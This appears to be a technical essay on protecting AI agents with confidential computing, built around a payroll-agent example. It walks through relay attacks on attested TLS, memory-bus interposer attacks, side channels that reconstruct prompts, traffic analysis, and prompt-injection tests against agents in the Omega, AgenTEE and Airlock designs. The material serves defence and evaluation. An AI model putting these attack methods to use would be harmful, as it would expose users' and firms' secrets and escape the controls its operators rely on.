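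In a relay attack, the attacker presents the correct machine's report as its own. Suppose an attacker at the hosting company has stolen the private TLS key that the payroll agent created for attestation. The supplier tries to connect to the agent, but the attacker's machine answers. The attacker's machine forwards the supplier's random number to the real agent, which returns a valid report containing that number and the agent's public key. The attacker's machine passes on the report and signs the handshake with the stolen key. Every check succeeds, so the supplier sends the secret prompt to the attacker.

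Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of binding the attestation report to the TLS connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven failed. Four of the methods each used one value: the client's ordinary TLS random number, a second random number for attestation, the server's public key, or the "early exporter", a value that TLS derives at the start of the handshake. The other three combined the attestation number with the public key, with the early exporter, or with both.

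*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that this result occurs because the processor signs the report before the keys that will encrypt the application's data exist. The report can include the agent's public key, but not anything derived from those later keys. An attacker who has the agent's private key can therefore present the report on a different connection.

An attacker who can steal a key from a CVM may still need a relay, because a key is only a few dozen bytes long and can leak when the rest of memory does not. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, says that an attacker could extract the key through physical access, side channels or related attacks on the processor. Sardar and colleagues add that bad random numbers could make a key predictable, and cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values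 while reporting success. A relay would also help an attacker who could read all of the CVM's memory, because the secret prompt isn't there yet when the supplier connects, and the relay would get the supplier to send it.

### Vendors and standards

The official record for CVE-2026-33697 covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. Sardar and colleagues found the same weakness in Contrast, in a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry body), and in Meta's specification. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

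Vendors' responses varied. *TLS and TEEs* reports that Cocos AI acknowledged the limits of its design and planned a fix, but had no patch available when the CVE appeared in March 2026. Cocos AI later published two more advisories, each scored 9.1 out of 10. In one, the verifier could accept an AMD report with an empty field for binding data. The Consortium's project closed its code repository in July. In September, Privasys, another vendor, replaced its vulnerable method with attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues said that month that Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published later in September, implies that Edgeless considers newer versions fixed.

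Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than the scores of most published hardware attacks. The same mistake appearing in several independent products is better evidence, because severity scores are a poor basis for comparison here. Two of the hardware attacks on the paper's list, TEE.fail and wiretap.fail, have no score because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their products' threat models.

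Engineers disagree about whether attestation during the handshake can be repaired. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding the report to a hash of the first message from each side. These messages contain both sides' fresh public values, so every connection has a different hash. If an attacker substituted its own value, the hash would no longer match the agent's report. If it forwarded the messages unchanged, it would not know the secrets needed to read the connection. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that this method resists relay attacks as effectively as attestation after the handshake.

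Sardar and colleagues reply that the method can't prevent relays because the bound value contains no secret shared by the two sides. Sheffer and colleagues have the stronger argument here, at least when all the TLS software runs inside the CVM. The attacker needs a report that matches its own connection, and keeping the hash secret adds nothing if the agent never signs such a report. The original study also did not include this method among the seven it covered. But Sheffer and colleagues concede that their design still needs formal validation, and earlier designs also looked sound until somebody analyzed them. Their proposal also allows the TLS software to run outside the TEE. The host could then obtain the keys that encrypt the traffic, which would defeat the payroll supplier's purpose.

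Attestation after the handshake avoids much of the dispute. Both sides can derive an extra value from the connection's shared secret. The agent includes this value in its report, and the supplier checks it against its own. A relay has separate connections to the supplier and the agent, with different values, so the check fails. The supplier can also ask for a new report later on the same connection. An IETF draft proposes a standard format. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which instead attests that the server's fresh public value for the current connection came from inside the protected environment. It works without changes to the application or its TLS library.

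Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, then sending a shared secret to the machines that pass and using it to set up the connection. His employer, Anjuna, sells this approach. It makes the order of events clearer, but the secret still has to reach the right machine. If the sender encrypts the secret with a public key from the attestation report, anyone who has stolen the private key can read it. In a diversion attack, the impostor is a genuine processor running the expected software, so it can attest. This contradicts Van Lare's claim that an impostor with identical software could not attest and so would never receive the secret.

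For the payroll agent, the supplier should require an ordinary certificate as well as attestation, as Sheffer and colleagues advise, and request the report after the handshake. It should also get a list of the permitted chips' identities from the hosting company in advance. The list protects against an attacker who has compromised another server, but it helps little if the hosting company is dishonest, since the company could include a compromised chip.

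### Confidential inference

Even with these protections, if the payroll agent sent its secret prompt and the salaries to a model on an ordinary server, the server's operator could read them. Confidential inference means running the model itself in a TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model owner, the data owner and the provider of the computers. Confidential inference can protect the data, the model's weights or both, and the two protections need separate designs. The payroll agent complicates this because it has two data owners. The firm owns the salaries and the supplier owns the prompt, and neither wants the other to have unrestricted use of its data.

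The supplier could keep everything on the rented server by using a confidential graphics card to run a model it is allowed to copy. Or it could use a remote provider whose service attests itself, and have the payroll agent check the service's attestation report before sending the first prompt. The remote option offers more models, since many model owners will not let customers have the weights. However, it adds a second chain of attestation, with its own expected measurements and its own connection that an attacker might relay.

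Model owners have a similar interest. A report by the research organization RAND, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be dangerous enough to attract the most capable states. The report also requires protection against physical attack, and somebody to specify, audit and sign the code in the TEE in advance. The audit matters because a TEE protects a program even if that program leaks the weights.

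Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of such a service into systemic and introduced ones. A flaw in a processor's memory protection is a systemic risk, because every service that relies on that processor inherits it. The unverified partitions in Contrast were an introduced risk, because they came from how its developers built the guest. Relay attacks are harder to classify. Most of the affected developers used the same kind of binding, so the flaw spread almost as widely as a hardware defect would, but a developer could have avoided it by attesting after the handshake.

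The distinction affects who can repair a problem. The payroll supplier can fix an introduced risk in its own software and release a new version with a new measurement. For a systemic risk, it must wait for AMD to provide a fix or move to different hardware. In the meantime, it can stop releasing secrets to machines with the affected firmware, which it can identify from their attestation reports.

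## Agents that trust neither the host nor each other

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) keeps the host out of the payroll agent's memory, but it does not separate programs running inside it from one another. If the firm ran the assistant in the same CVM, both agents would share one guest kernel. An attacker who took control of the assistant through an e-mail and then exploited that kernel could read the salaries and the secret prompt.

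Each agent could have its own CVM. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a CVM on an AMD server took about 18 seconds to start, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. Each CVM also keeps its own kernel and system software in memory, and AMD's SEV-SNP limits a host to about 500 CVMs at a time.

Suppose the payroll supplier sells its agent to 2,000 firms and gives each firm's copy its own CVM. At 500 CVMs per host, these fill four hosts. If every host also runs the language model in a CVM, the supplier needs a fifth host. Starting 500 CVMs one after another would take about two and a half hours, although a host could start several at once.

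A supplier with 2,000 customers can afford five servers. The delay is a bigger problem for agents that start on demand. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using twelve hours of request times from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With one CVM per agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds for their agent, more than 22 times as long as with containers. The median wait was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers. The researchers assigned the requests to agents at random, so the delays for real customers could be quite different.

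Omega, a research system built by Bodea and colleagues, puts many agents in one CVM and separates them there, while another research system, AgenTEE, splits a single agent across several CVMs.

### Omega's privilege levels

In Omega's threat model, the adversary controls the whole cloud infrastructure, including the hypervisor, the storage and the network. Omega must protect each agent from this adversary and from the other agents in the CVM. It treats agents, models and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them. Physical attacks, side channels and denial of service are out of scope.

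Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed measurement, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise. This assumption fits agents badly because prompt injection can compromise an agent after it has been measured. In practice, Omega still restricts a compromised agent's memory and tool calls, and the researchers test it against injected prompts, so the system is designed to resist some attacks that its threat model excludes.

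SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside a CVM, and Omega uses three of them. The reverse map table also records what each level may do with each page of memory.

| Level | Software | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures the software as it loads; sets the page permissions of the lower levels |
| 1 | Trusted Agent Platform and orchestrator | Manage memory, storage and the graphics card; start agents and check their actions |
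| 2 | Agents and the language model service | Run in separate compartments with no direct access to disk or network |

If the payroll agent tries to read the orchestrator's memory, the processor compares the agent's level with the permissions in the table and blocks the access.

There are far too few levels, only four, for every agent to have its own, so all agents run at level 2. Omega separates them with page tables, much as an ordinary operating system separates processes. The platform writes each agent's tables so that they cover only that agent's compartment, which Omega calls a trustlet.

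The hardware levels therefore protect the platform from the agents, while the platform's software protects the agents from one another. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the platform gains access to every agent in the CVM, but not to the monitor at level 0. The prototype's platform runs on Linux, so the recent record of Linux kernel flaws is relevant to this risk. The risk also depends heavily on the interface between agents and platform. Omega's interface has only nine calls, such as those for querying the model or saving the agent's state. An agent that also needs compilers and package managers would need something closer to the full Linux interface, which would give an attacker many more potential flaws to exploit.

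The language model runs in its own compartment and uses a confidential graphics card. Before first use, the platform checks the card's attestation and sets up an encrypted channel to it. The agents send prompts and receive answers but cannot read the model's weights. One service can batch requests from many agents, so the supplier's customers could share a model without sharing their records.

### Messages, policies and the log

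Suppose the supplier divides its product into an agent that calculates pay and another that looks up tax rules. The first agent sends the orchestrator a request to message the second. The orchestrator checks the request against a policy and passes the message through shared memory. The message never leaves the CVM's protected memory, so Omega doesn't need to encrypt it or send it over a network. In a test with two agents, passing messages this way was three to seven times faster than sending them over HTTP.

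The orchestrator applies policies to messages between agents and to calls to outside tools. It does not restrict what an agent may ask the model, because a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it. For a firm with 40 employees, a policy for the payroll agent might read:

`pay :- endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("transfer") ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 40)`

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `le` means "less than or equal to". The rule permits a transfer only through the bank's tool server and at most 40 times. Omega translates the rule into the language of Open Policy Agent, an existing policy engine, and evaluates it outside the agent. The supplier can write the rule as a template and let the firm fill in the values.

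This meets the firm's need for a rule that no prompt can change. But the example rule would still allow 40 transfers to one stranger's account, so the firm should also restrict the account numbers or add `userAllows`, which requires a person to approve each call.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack, including data theft and repeated purchases. Each test combined 20 ordinary requests with an injected instruction, and they ran it ten times with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks worked without a policy, and none worked with one. However, the policy stops attacks that change the amount of a bank transfer only if the user notices the change and refuses approval.

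The researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, and used imitation tools, so the test shows that Omega enforces a suitable rule, but not that a firm would think of the rule in advance. Blocking an attack didn't always let the agent complete its task. The model chose the correct tool call for 99% of requests without an injection, 71% with one, and 81% with an injection and the policy active. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a typical model request takes.

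Omega records launches, model requests, tool calls and policy decisions in an append-only log, and returns the relevant entries with each result. The host controls the storage that holds the log, so Omega encrypts each entry and gives it a number from a trusted counter. If the host restores an older copy of the disk, the numbers no longer match the counter. Omega protects the agents' long-term memory in the same way.

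### Layered attestation

Omega measures its software in layers and reuses the results, so a customer doesn't have to check everything again whenever the supplier adds an agent. A single measurement of the whole CVM would require that, because each added agent would change it.

AMD's Secure Processor measures the monitor when the CVM starts. The monitor then loads the guest firmware, which loads the platform. Omega records measurements of the firmware and the platform in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to store such measurements. Startup continues only if both measurements match the values stored in the monitor. The platform also obtains an attestation report from the graphics card.

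A new user attests the platform much as the payroll supplier attests a single CVM, but Omega's hardware report also contains a hash of the graphics card's report. The user then completes a key exchange using the public key whose hash is in the report, and encrypts later requests with the resulting shared key.

Omega measures an agent, its model and its built-in policy the first time somebody uses them and keeps the measurements in protected memory. For each task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, then combines these measurements with the stored ones and a fresh random number from the user. The firm can then check which version of the agent and which model produced a set of payslips. The firm can tell if the measured version has changed, but it cannot read the supplier's prompt.

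Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Repeating all of these steps for each task would add nearly 26 seconds, but reusing the platform, model and agent measurements reduces that to about 0.2 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues also verified the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. The attacker in their model can read, change and drop any message on the network, and the number of users and Omega instances has no limit. The first property they proved is, in slightly simplified notation:

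`AttU(U, c, s) @ i ⟹ (∃j. AttG(c, s) @ j) ∧ ¬(∃k. K(s) @ k)`

Under the first property, if a user accepts a shared key for an Omega instance with a given configuration, then a genuine instance with that configuration established the key, and the attacker never knows it. Under the second, if the user accepts a result for a request, then a genuine instance computed it earlier with the required agent and model, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result.

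The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies its agents. An attacker who extracted the instance's private key could calculate `s`, so the first property can hold only while that key stays secret. Relay attacks on attested TLS depend on stealing such a key. The proof covers the protocol, not the program that implements it. A "correct" result is one that the measured software produced, so if the payroll model misreads a tax table, the wrong payslip still passes verification.

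### What Bodea and colleagues measured

The measured prototype ran without Omega's privilege-level isolation or trusted startup sequence. The performance figures therefore show how fast many agents can run in one CVM, but do not test the barrier meant to protect the platform from those agents.

Bodea and colleagues separately estimated that the missing isolation would add between 0.005% and 0.03% to the total time. They based this on a measured 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds, to switch between privilege levels and back. In the benchmark, an agent made three calls to Omega when it started and two in each round of its loop. The estimate covers only calls to Omega's own interface. The coding agent opens thousands of files when it compiles a program, and if each of those operations required a switch, the isolation would add much more time.

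The comparison systems ran each agent in a container, an ordinary virtual machine or a CVM, and all the agents shared one model service. The test server had two 96-core AMD processors and one NVIDIA H100. The container and ordinary virtual machine versions used the H100 without confidential computing.

| Omega compared with | One CVM per agent | One ordinary virtual machine per agent | One container per agent |
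|---|---|---|---|
| Agent start-up | 181 times faster | 65 times faster | 3.3 times slower |
| Peak memory with idle agents | 10.6 times lower | 5.7 times lower | 1.54 GiB higher |
| Latency per turn | 5–20% lower | 7% higher on average | 36% higher on average |

The start-up figures work out to about a tenth of a second per agent. Omega is so much faster because it only has to start another compartment in a CVM that is already running. The latency results come from running a small Llama model on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites such as shops and forums. The latency results leave out the time Omega needs to compute measurements.

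Given the 36% gap between Omega and containers, Bodea and colleagues overstate Omega's performance when they say it matches that of non-confidential deployments. But most of the gap seems to come from virtualization rather than confidentiality, because Omega was only 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines. The payroll supplier would never accept containers on an untrusted host, so the relevant comparison for it is with one CVM per agent, which Omega beat on all three measures.

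### AgenTEE's separate machines

In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) run an agent on a phone or another edge device so that the user's data can stay there. The agent's developer doesn't want the device's owner to copy its prompt, and the model's developer doesn't want the owner to copy the weights. An application that the agent uses, such as a banking service, may hold passwords that neither developer should see.

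AgenTEE's threat model follows from these interests. The user trusts the device, but the three providers trust neither one another nor the device's operating system or hypervisor. Everyone trusts the processor and its firmware. The model excludes physical attacks and side channels in the processor.

AgenTEE uses realms, the CVMs of Arm's CCA. It runs the agent's harness in one realm, the model in another, and third-party applications in realms of their own. Abdollahi and colleagues report that the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that manages the realms, has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor that the realms no longer have to trust.

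Each realm starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. As with the payroll agent's single CVM, the owner verifies the realm's attestation over TLS before sending secrets such as the prompt or the weights. Each owner must therefore guard against relay attacks on its own connection.

Next, the realms attest to one another, as in CAEC, an earlier design by some of the same researchers. The agent's realm must verify that it is sending prompts to the expected model and not to a program substituted by the host, and the model's realm must likewise verify the agent. The RMM then maps a region of memory into both realms and blocks the host from accessing it. Abdollahi and colleagues call this confidential shared memory. The agent writes a prompt into the region, and the model reads it and writes its answer there. Without this region, the realms would have to encrypt each message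 and pass it through memory that the host can read.

The user types requests into an ordinary application, which forwards them to the agent's realm. The application can see the questions and answers but not the prompt, the weights or the model's cache. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier text, which an attacker might use to reconstruct the prompt.

### Nearly five minutes for an answer

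Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small language models. They compared AgenTEE with two ordinary processes and with two ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median time in seconds for a complete answer over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Processes | Virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's increase over processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 5.1% |
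| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 | 284.9 | 289.6 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 | 169.0 | 170.8 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 | 473.3 | 485.2 | 4.9% |

The published overhead for the last row is 4.08%, but calculating it from the latencies gives 4.9%. Both figures are consistent with the paper's main claim of less than 5.15% overhead.

That claim covers the whole exchange between agent and model. For the chatbot with GPT-2, the model's own running time rose by 6.57%. The overall increase was smaller because the version with ordinary processes spent an extra 1.3 seconds outside the model, while AgenTEE spent 0.03 seconds. Why ordinary processes were so slow at this is unclear, and with only nine queries, the difference may be measurement noise.

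The answers took minutes because the test used a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive board, and ran the models on its main processor. Such slow answers make it difficult to judge the communication overhead. A delay of a few milliseconds per message is negligible in a five-minute answer but could matter on a device that answers in a second. Abdollahi and colleagues measured only the agent and model realms, so the overhead of putting third-party applications in realms is unknown, as are each realm's start-up time and memory needs.

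The experiment used the board because no processor with CCA was on the market. OpenCCA, the software that ran on it, imitates realms without the hardware checks that would keep the host out. The experiment therefore estimates AgenTEE's speed but does not demonstrate its protection.

In November 2025, Microsoft described its Cobalt 200 server processor as implementing CCA. Kishan (2026) reports in *Ignite 2026* that virtual machines on this processor are now generally available in 14 regions of Microsoft's cloud. Yet Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) write in *Airlock*, a paper from the same month, that no commercial CCA-capable processor was available, although their conclusion names Cobalt as a CCA-capable platform.

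Both accounts may be right. Processors with CCA are in commercial use, but a customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine on a Cobalt 200 does not get a realm. AgenTEE also requires changes to the RMM, which is firmware that a cloud customer cannot normally replace. The payroll supplier therefore couldn't deploy AgenTEE on these processors unless the cloud provider offered realms and adopted the modified firmware.

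### The reach of one compromised agent

Both designs keep the host out, so the choice between them depends largely on what happens when an attacker takes over one of the agents.

| | Omega | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|
| Software that everyone must trust | Firmware, plus the monitor, platform and orchestrator inside the CVM | Firmware, including the modified RMM |
| Reach of an agent captured by prompt injection | Its own memory and the actions its policy allows | Its own realm and anything the other components will do for it |
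| Reach after the attacker also exploits the kernel beneath the agent | Every agent in the CVM, and the policy engine | Still one realm |
| Main cost | One flaw in the platform can expose many customers | A kernel and a share of memory for each component |

AgenTEE isolates agents more strongly than Omega does, but Omega has better control over what an agent does across the isolation boundary. Although AgenTEE's realms cannot read each other's memory, the design has no policy engine. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the banking application will receive the agent's requests over an attested channel and may well carry them out. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that AgenTEE does not consider malicious agents.

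Airlock addresses this problem by putting the agent in one CVM and a supervisor in another. The supervisor holds the policies and the real credentials and writes the log. The RMM stops the agent's CVM from sharing any memory with the host, so the agent has to send all its file and network requests to the supervisor. The agent works with fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved addresses. Even an attacker who controls the kernel in the agent's CVM cannot change the policies or read the real credentials.

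In Omega, by contrast, the platform is the kernel beneath the agents, and the policy engine runs at the same privilege level as the platform. In the full design, the hardware would prevent a compromised agent from accessing either, but an attacker who broke into the platform could turn off the policies for every agent.

Running the supervisor in a separate CVM slows tasks down. On a similar prototype board, Abdollahi and colleagues ran twelve agent tasks six times each, first with the supervisor and agent in one CVM and then in two. Average task time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Most of each task was spent waiting for a remote model. Excluding the model and remote tools, the average rose 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Airlock can also copy its log to an outside ledger before it opens a new encrypted web connection, so that an attacker who later takes over the supervisor cannot erase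 the evidence. Copying the log added another 4% to the total time.

### The payroll agent under both designs

To use Omega, the supplier would register its agent, prompt and policy template, and the firm would attest the platform and fill in its payment limits. The rented server would need an AMD processor and a confidential graphics card. The firm and the supplier would both have to trust Omega's platform, since it can read both the salaries and the prompt. The firm could add the assistant to the same CVM, but it should leave the coding agent in its own microVM, because otherwise a flaw in the platform would give that agent's code a way to reach the salaries.

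AgenTEE's layout would put the supplier's harness and prompt in one CVM, the model in a second, and the firm's salary database in a third. Each owner would attest the others' CVMs before releasing anything. This layout suits two data owners, because the firm could keep its full records in the database and give the harness only the fields it needs for this month's pay. The supplier cannot run AgenTEE on an AMD server, but it could build the same layout from ordinary CVMs. Communication would be slower, because the CVMs would exchange encrypted messages over a network instead of using confidential shared memory.

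The separate CVMs are the better choice for one firm. Three machines are well below the limit of 500, and an 18-second start-up hardly matters for an agent that runs for months. The firm should add a fourth CVM for a supervisor, as in Airlock, because the database and the bank would otherwise carry out instructions from a compromised payroll agent. On AMD hardware, this setup would be weaker than Airlock, which uses modified Arm firmware to block the agent's other routes to the host.

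The supplier with 2,000 customers has more reason to want Omega. It could still split their agents among several CVMs. Twenty CVMs with 100 agents each would be well below AMD's limit for a single host, though the host would also need enough memory and processor time for the agents. If each CVM added the 1.54 GiB that Bodea and colleagues measured, the twenty would need about 31 GiB. A flaw in the platform would let one captured agent reach the records of 100 firms instead of 2,000, though an attacker could try the same exploit in the other CVMs.

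The graphics card makes this grouping harder. NVIDIA lets an operator divide a card into at most seven parts, so twenty CVMs could not each have a part of one card. They could send their prompts to a separate CVM that runs the model, but would then lose the fast shared memory between agent and model. The supplier would also have to wait for a version of Omega with working privilege levels before trusting it with salary data.

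## What confidential computing leaves exposed

Designs for confidential agents commonly leave denial of service, physical attacks and side channels out of their threat models, and Omega leaves out all three. But the hosting company, which the payroll supplier does not trust, is well placed to carry out each of them.

Denial of service is the safest threat for the supplier to leave out of its threat model. If the host stops the agent on payday, employees complain the same day and the supplier can restart it on another server, whereas a stolen salary list may leave no sign. But if the host stops the agent after the bank accepts a transfer and before the agent records it, the restarted agent may pay the employee twice. To prevent this, the supplier should give each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once.

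### Circuit boards on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the processor. Intel (2025) describes WireTap's interposer as passive and Battering RAM's as active, because WireTap only reads the encrypted traffic while Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses.

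Memory encryption fails to stop these attacks because of two compromises in its design. Server processors encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so an attacker can learn to recognise values without the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) attributes this to the effort to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The processors also don't check that memory holds the latest version of the data. DDRop makes the memory discard selected updates, and the processor then decrypts the old data without detecting that it is out of date.

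The equipment for these attacks is cheap. The costs below come from Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, KU Leuven's announcement about Battering RAM, and the researchers behind the other two attacks. DDR5 is a newer type of memory than DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports for Intel SGX |
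| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a signing key from a program in an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Access to the memory of Intel TDX virtual machines; forged launch measurements |

An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs access to the server and, for TEE.fail and DDRop, control of its privileged software. A hosting company has both. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop takes one brief visit to install and then runs entirely from software. They say an attacker could get that access through technicians, contractors, tampering during shipment or legal compulsion.

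Neither manufacturer treats these attacks as flaws in its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that the attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. They advise that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", although people usually use a TEE to avoid having to trust the cloud.

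Flashbots, which runs one of the systems in the TEE.fail study, replies that the researchers attacked a laboratory copy and that its own threat model is unchanged. This is a fair answer for an operator that trusts its data center. The payroll supplier might trust the hosting company to guard its server room but not trust every administrator who can log in remotely. Confidential computing would then limit the people who could read the salaries to those who can physically open the server. If the supplier distrusts the company as a whole, its threat model has to include physical attacks.

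### Harm beyond the attacked server

A stolen attestation key can harm people who have never used the server it came from. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a server that Intel's system still rated as fully up to date. They could then use any computer, even one without a TEE, to sign a report containing any measurement.

Suppose an attacker buys one Intel server, steals its key and gets the supplier to connect to an ordinary computer. The attacker uses the stolen key to forge a report containing the measurement the supplier expects, so the supplier sends the secret prompt and the disk key. This works even if the supplier's real server is in a well-guarded building with its own keys intact, because the supplier accepts any genuine Intel processor and the attacker needs to compromise only one.

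Systems that share one secret among many machines are even more exposed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap's researchers used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and received the network's shared secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single machine and used it to obtain the network's master key, on which every user's contracts depended, regardless of which machine had processed them.

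Researchers have passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics card in another computer as coming from their own machine. A customer who checks the processor's report and the card's report separately may therefore approve a machine whose card offers no protection. The customer also needs evidence that the processor and card are in the same machine.

On AMD, the stolen key belonged to a program inside the CVM, so it could not sign reports for other machines. But an attacker who stole the payroll agent's TLS key this way could mount a relay attack.

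Flashbots points out that attestation identifies the code but not where it is running. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify the machine's location or accept only listed processors. Such a list helps against the diversion attack on attested TLS and also keeps out keys stolen from unlisted servers. The manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key if someone discovers the theft.

### Attacks from the host's own software

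Some recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious host software can misdirect the AMD Secure Processor's memory traffic during startup. The processor proceeds as if it had prepared the reverse map table, but critical protections remain uninitialized. The hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory and forge valid attestation reports.

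Mior is more serious for the payroll supplier than DDRop, because the supplier uses an AMD server and a remote administrator might be able to carry out the attack. SEV-SNP is also supposed to stop this kind of attack, so the supplier can reasonably expect a fix. If a fix raises the firmware version, the supplier can refuse reports from machines with older firmware, including forged reports.

*SKYFALL* presents another attack by privileged software. The attack exposes part of a CVM's state by recovering data left in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

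Other side channels reveal only which parts of memory a program uses, but this can be enough to recover the text it processes. Before a language model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or fragment in a table and replaces it with a number. Each fragment's lookup reads a different part of memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host could reconstruct a prompt on Intel TDX by observing these lookups, without decrypting any memory. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting tokenizers, cites a reconstruction similarity of over 90% across several model families. A confidential graphics card doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor.

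The manufacturers again disagree with the researchers about who is responsible. *TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's position that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance, and AMD's position that the techniques are known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. *SNPeek*, which presents a toolkit for tracing side channels on AMD processors, reports much the same answer from AMD, although AMD also points to newer protections in Zen 5.

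Intel's answer is technically sound. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same for every input, and found the slowdown acceptable. But the supplier would have to examine every component that handles salaries. A database that finds an employee's record through an index may leak in a similar way, and it is much harder to rewrite than a tokenizer. The supplier cannot safely ignore side channels on a host it distrusts, but it can start with the components that handle the most sensitive text.

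### What message sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the content of network traffic but not its size, direction or timing. A model that streams its reply sends each piece of text as soon as it is ready, and longer pieces make larger packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used encrypted traffic to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

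In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested what an observer can learn without seeing the content or network addresses of the traffic. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining. They trained a classifier to label some of the recordings and tested it on others.

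| What the observer tries to identify | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is replying | 97.7% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent, from the reply alone | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten tasks a team is doing, from all its agents' traffic | 85–86% | 10% |
| The same, from one agent's traffic | 66.5–78% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives 76.7% for the kind of prompt, but the detailed results support the lower figure.

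These conditions favored the observer, who had examples of every possible answer and knew where each recording began and ended. The agent teams all used one small model on a local server, so other traffic caused little interference. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was tested on teams with a different communication structure from the ones it was trained on. An observer on the open internet would probably do worse than the results in the table.

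Rewording the prompts reduced model identification only from 93.2% to 69.5%, and an attacker could presumably recover some of that loss by training on reworded prompts. Hiding packet sizes alone would barely help, because the classifier still reached 95.8% without them. It relied mostly on bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction.

Tool calls also leave patterns in encrypted traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, which identifies the agent from that traffic. It scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false matches and missed ones. The paper notes that major providers already pad replies and send several pieces of text together, but these defenses mainly address attacks based on packet size alone.

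The hosting company probably already knows that the payroll agent does payroll, but the agent's network traffic can reveal more. If the agent opens one connection to the bank for each payment, the number of connections shows the number of employees. An extra payment mid-month may mean that somebody has left. The traffic could also identify the supplier's model, which may be a trade secret.

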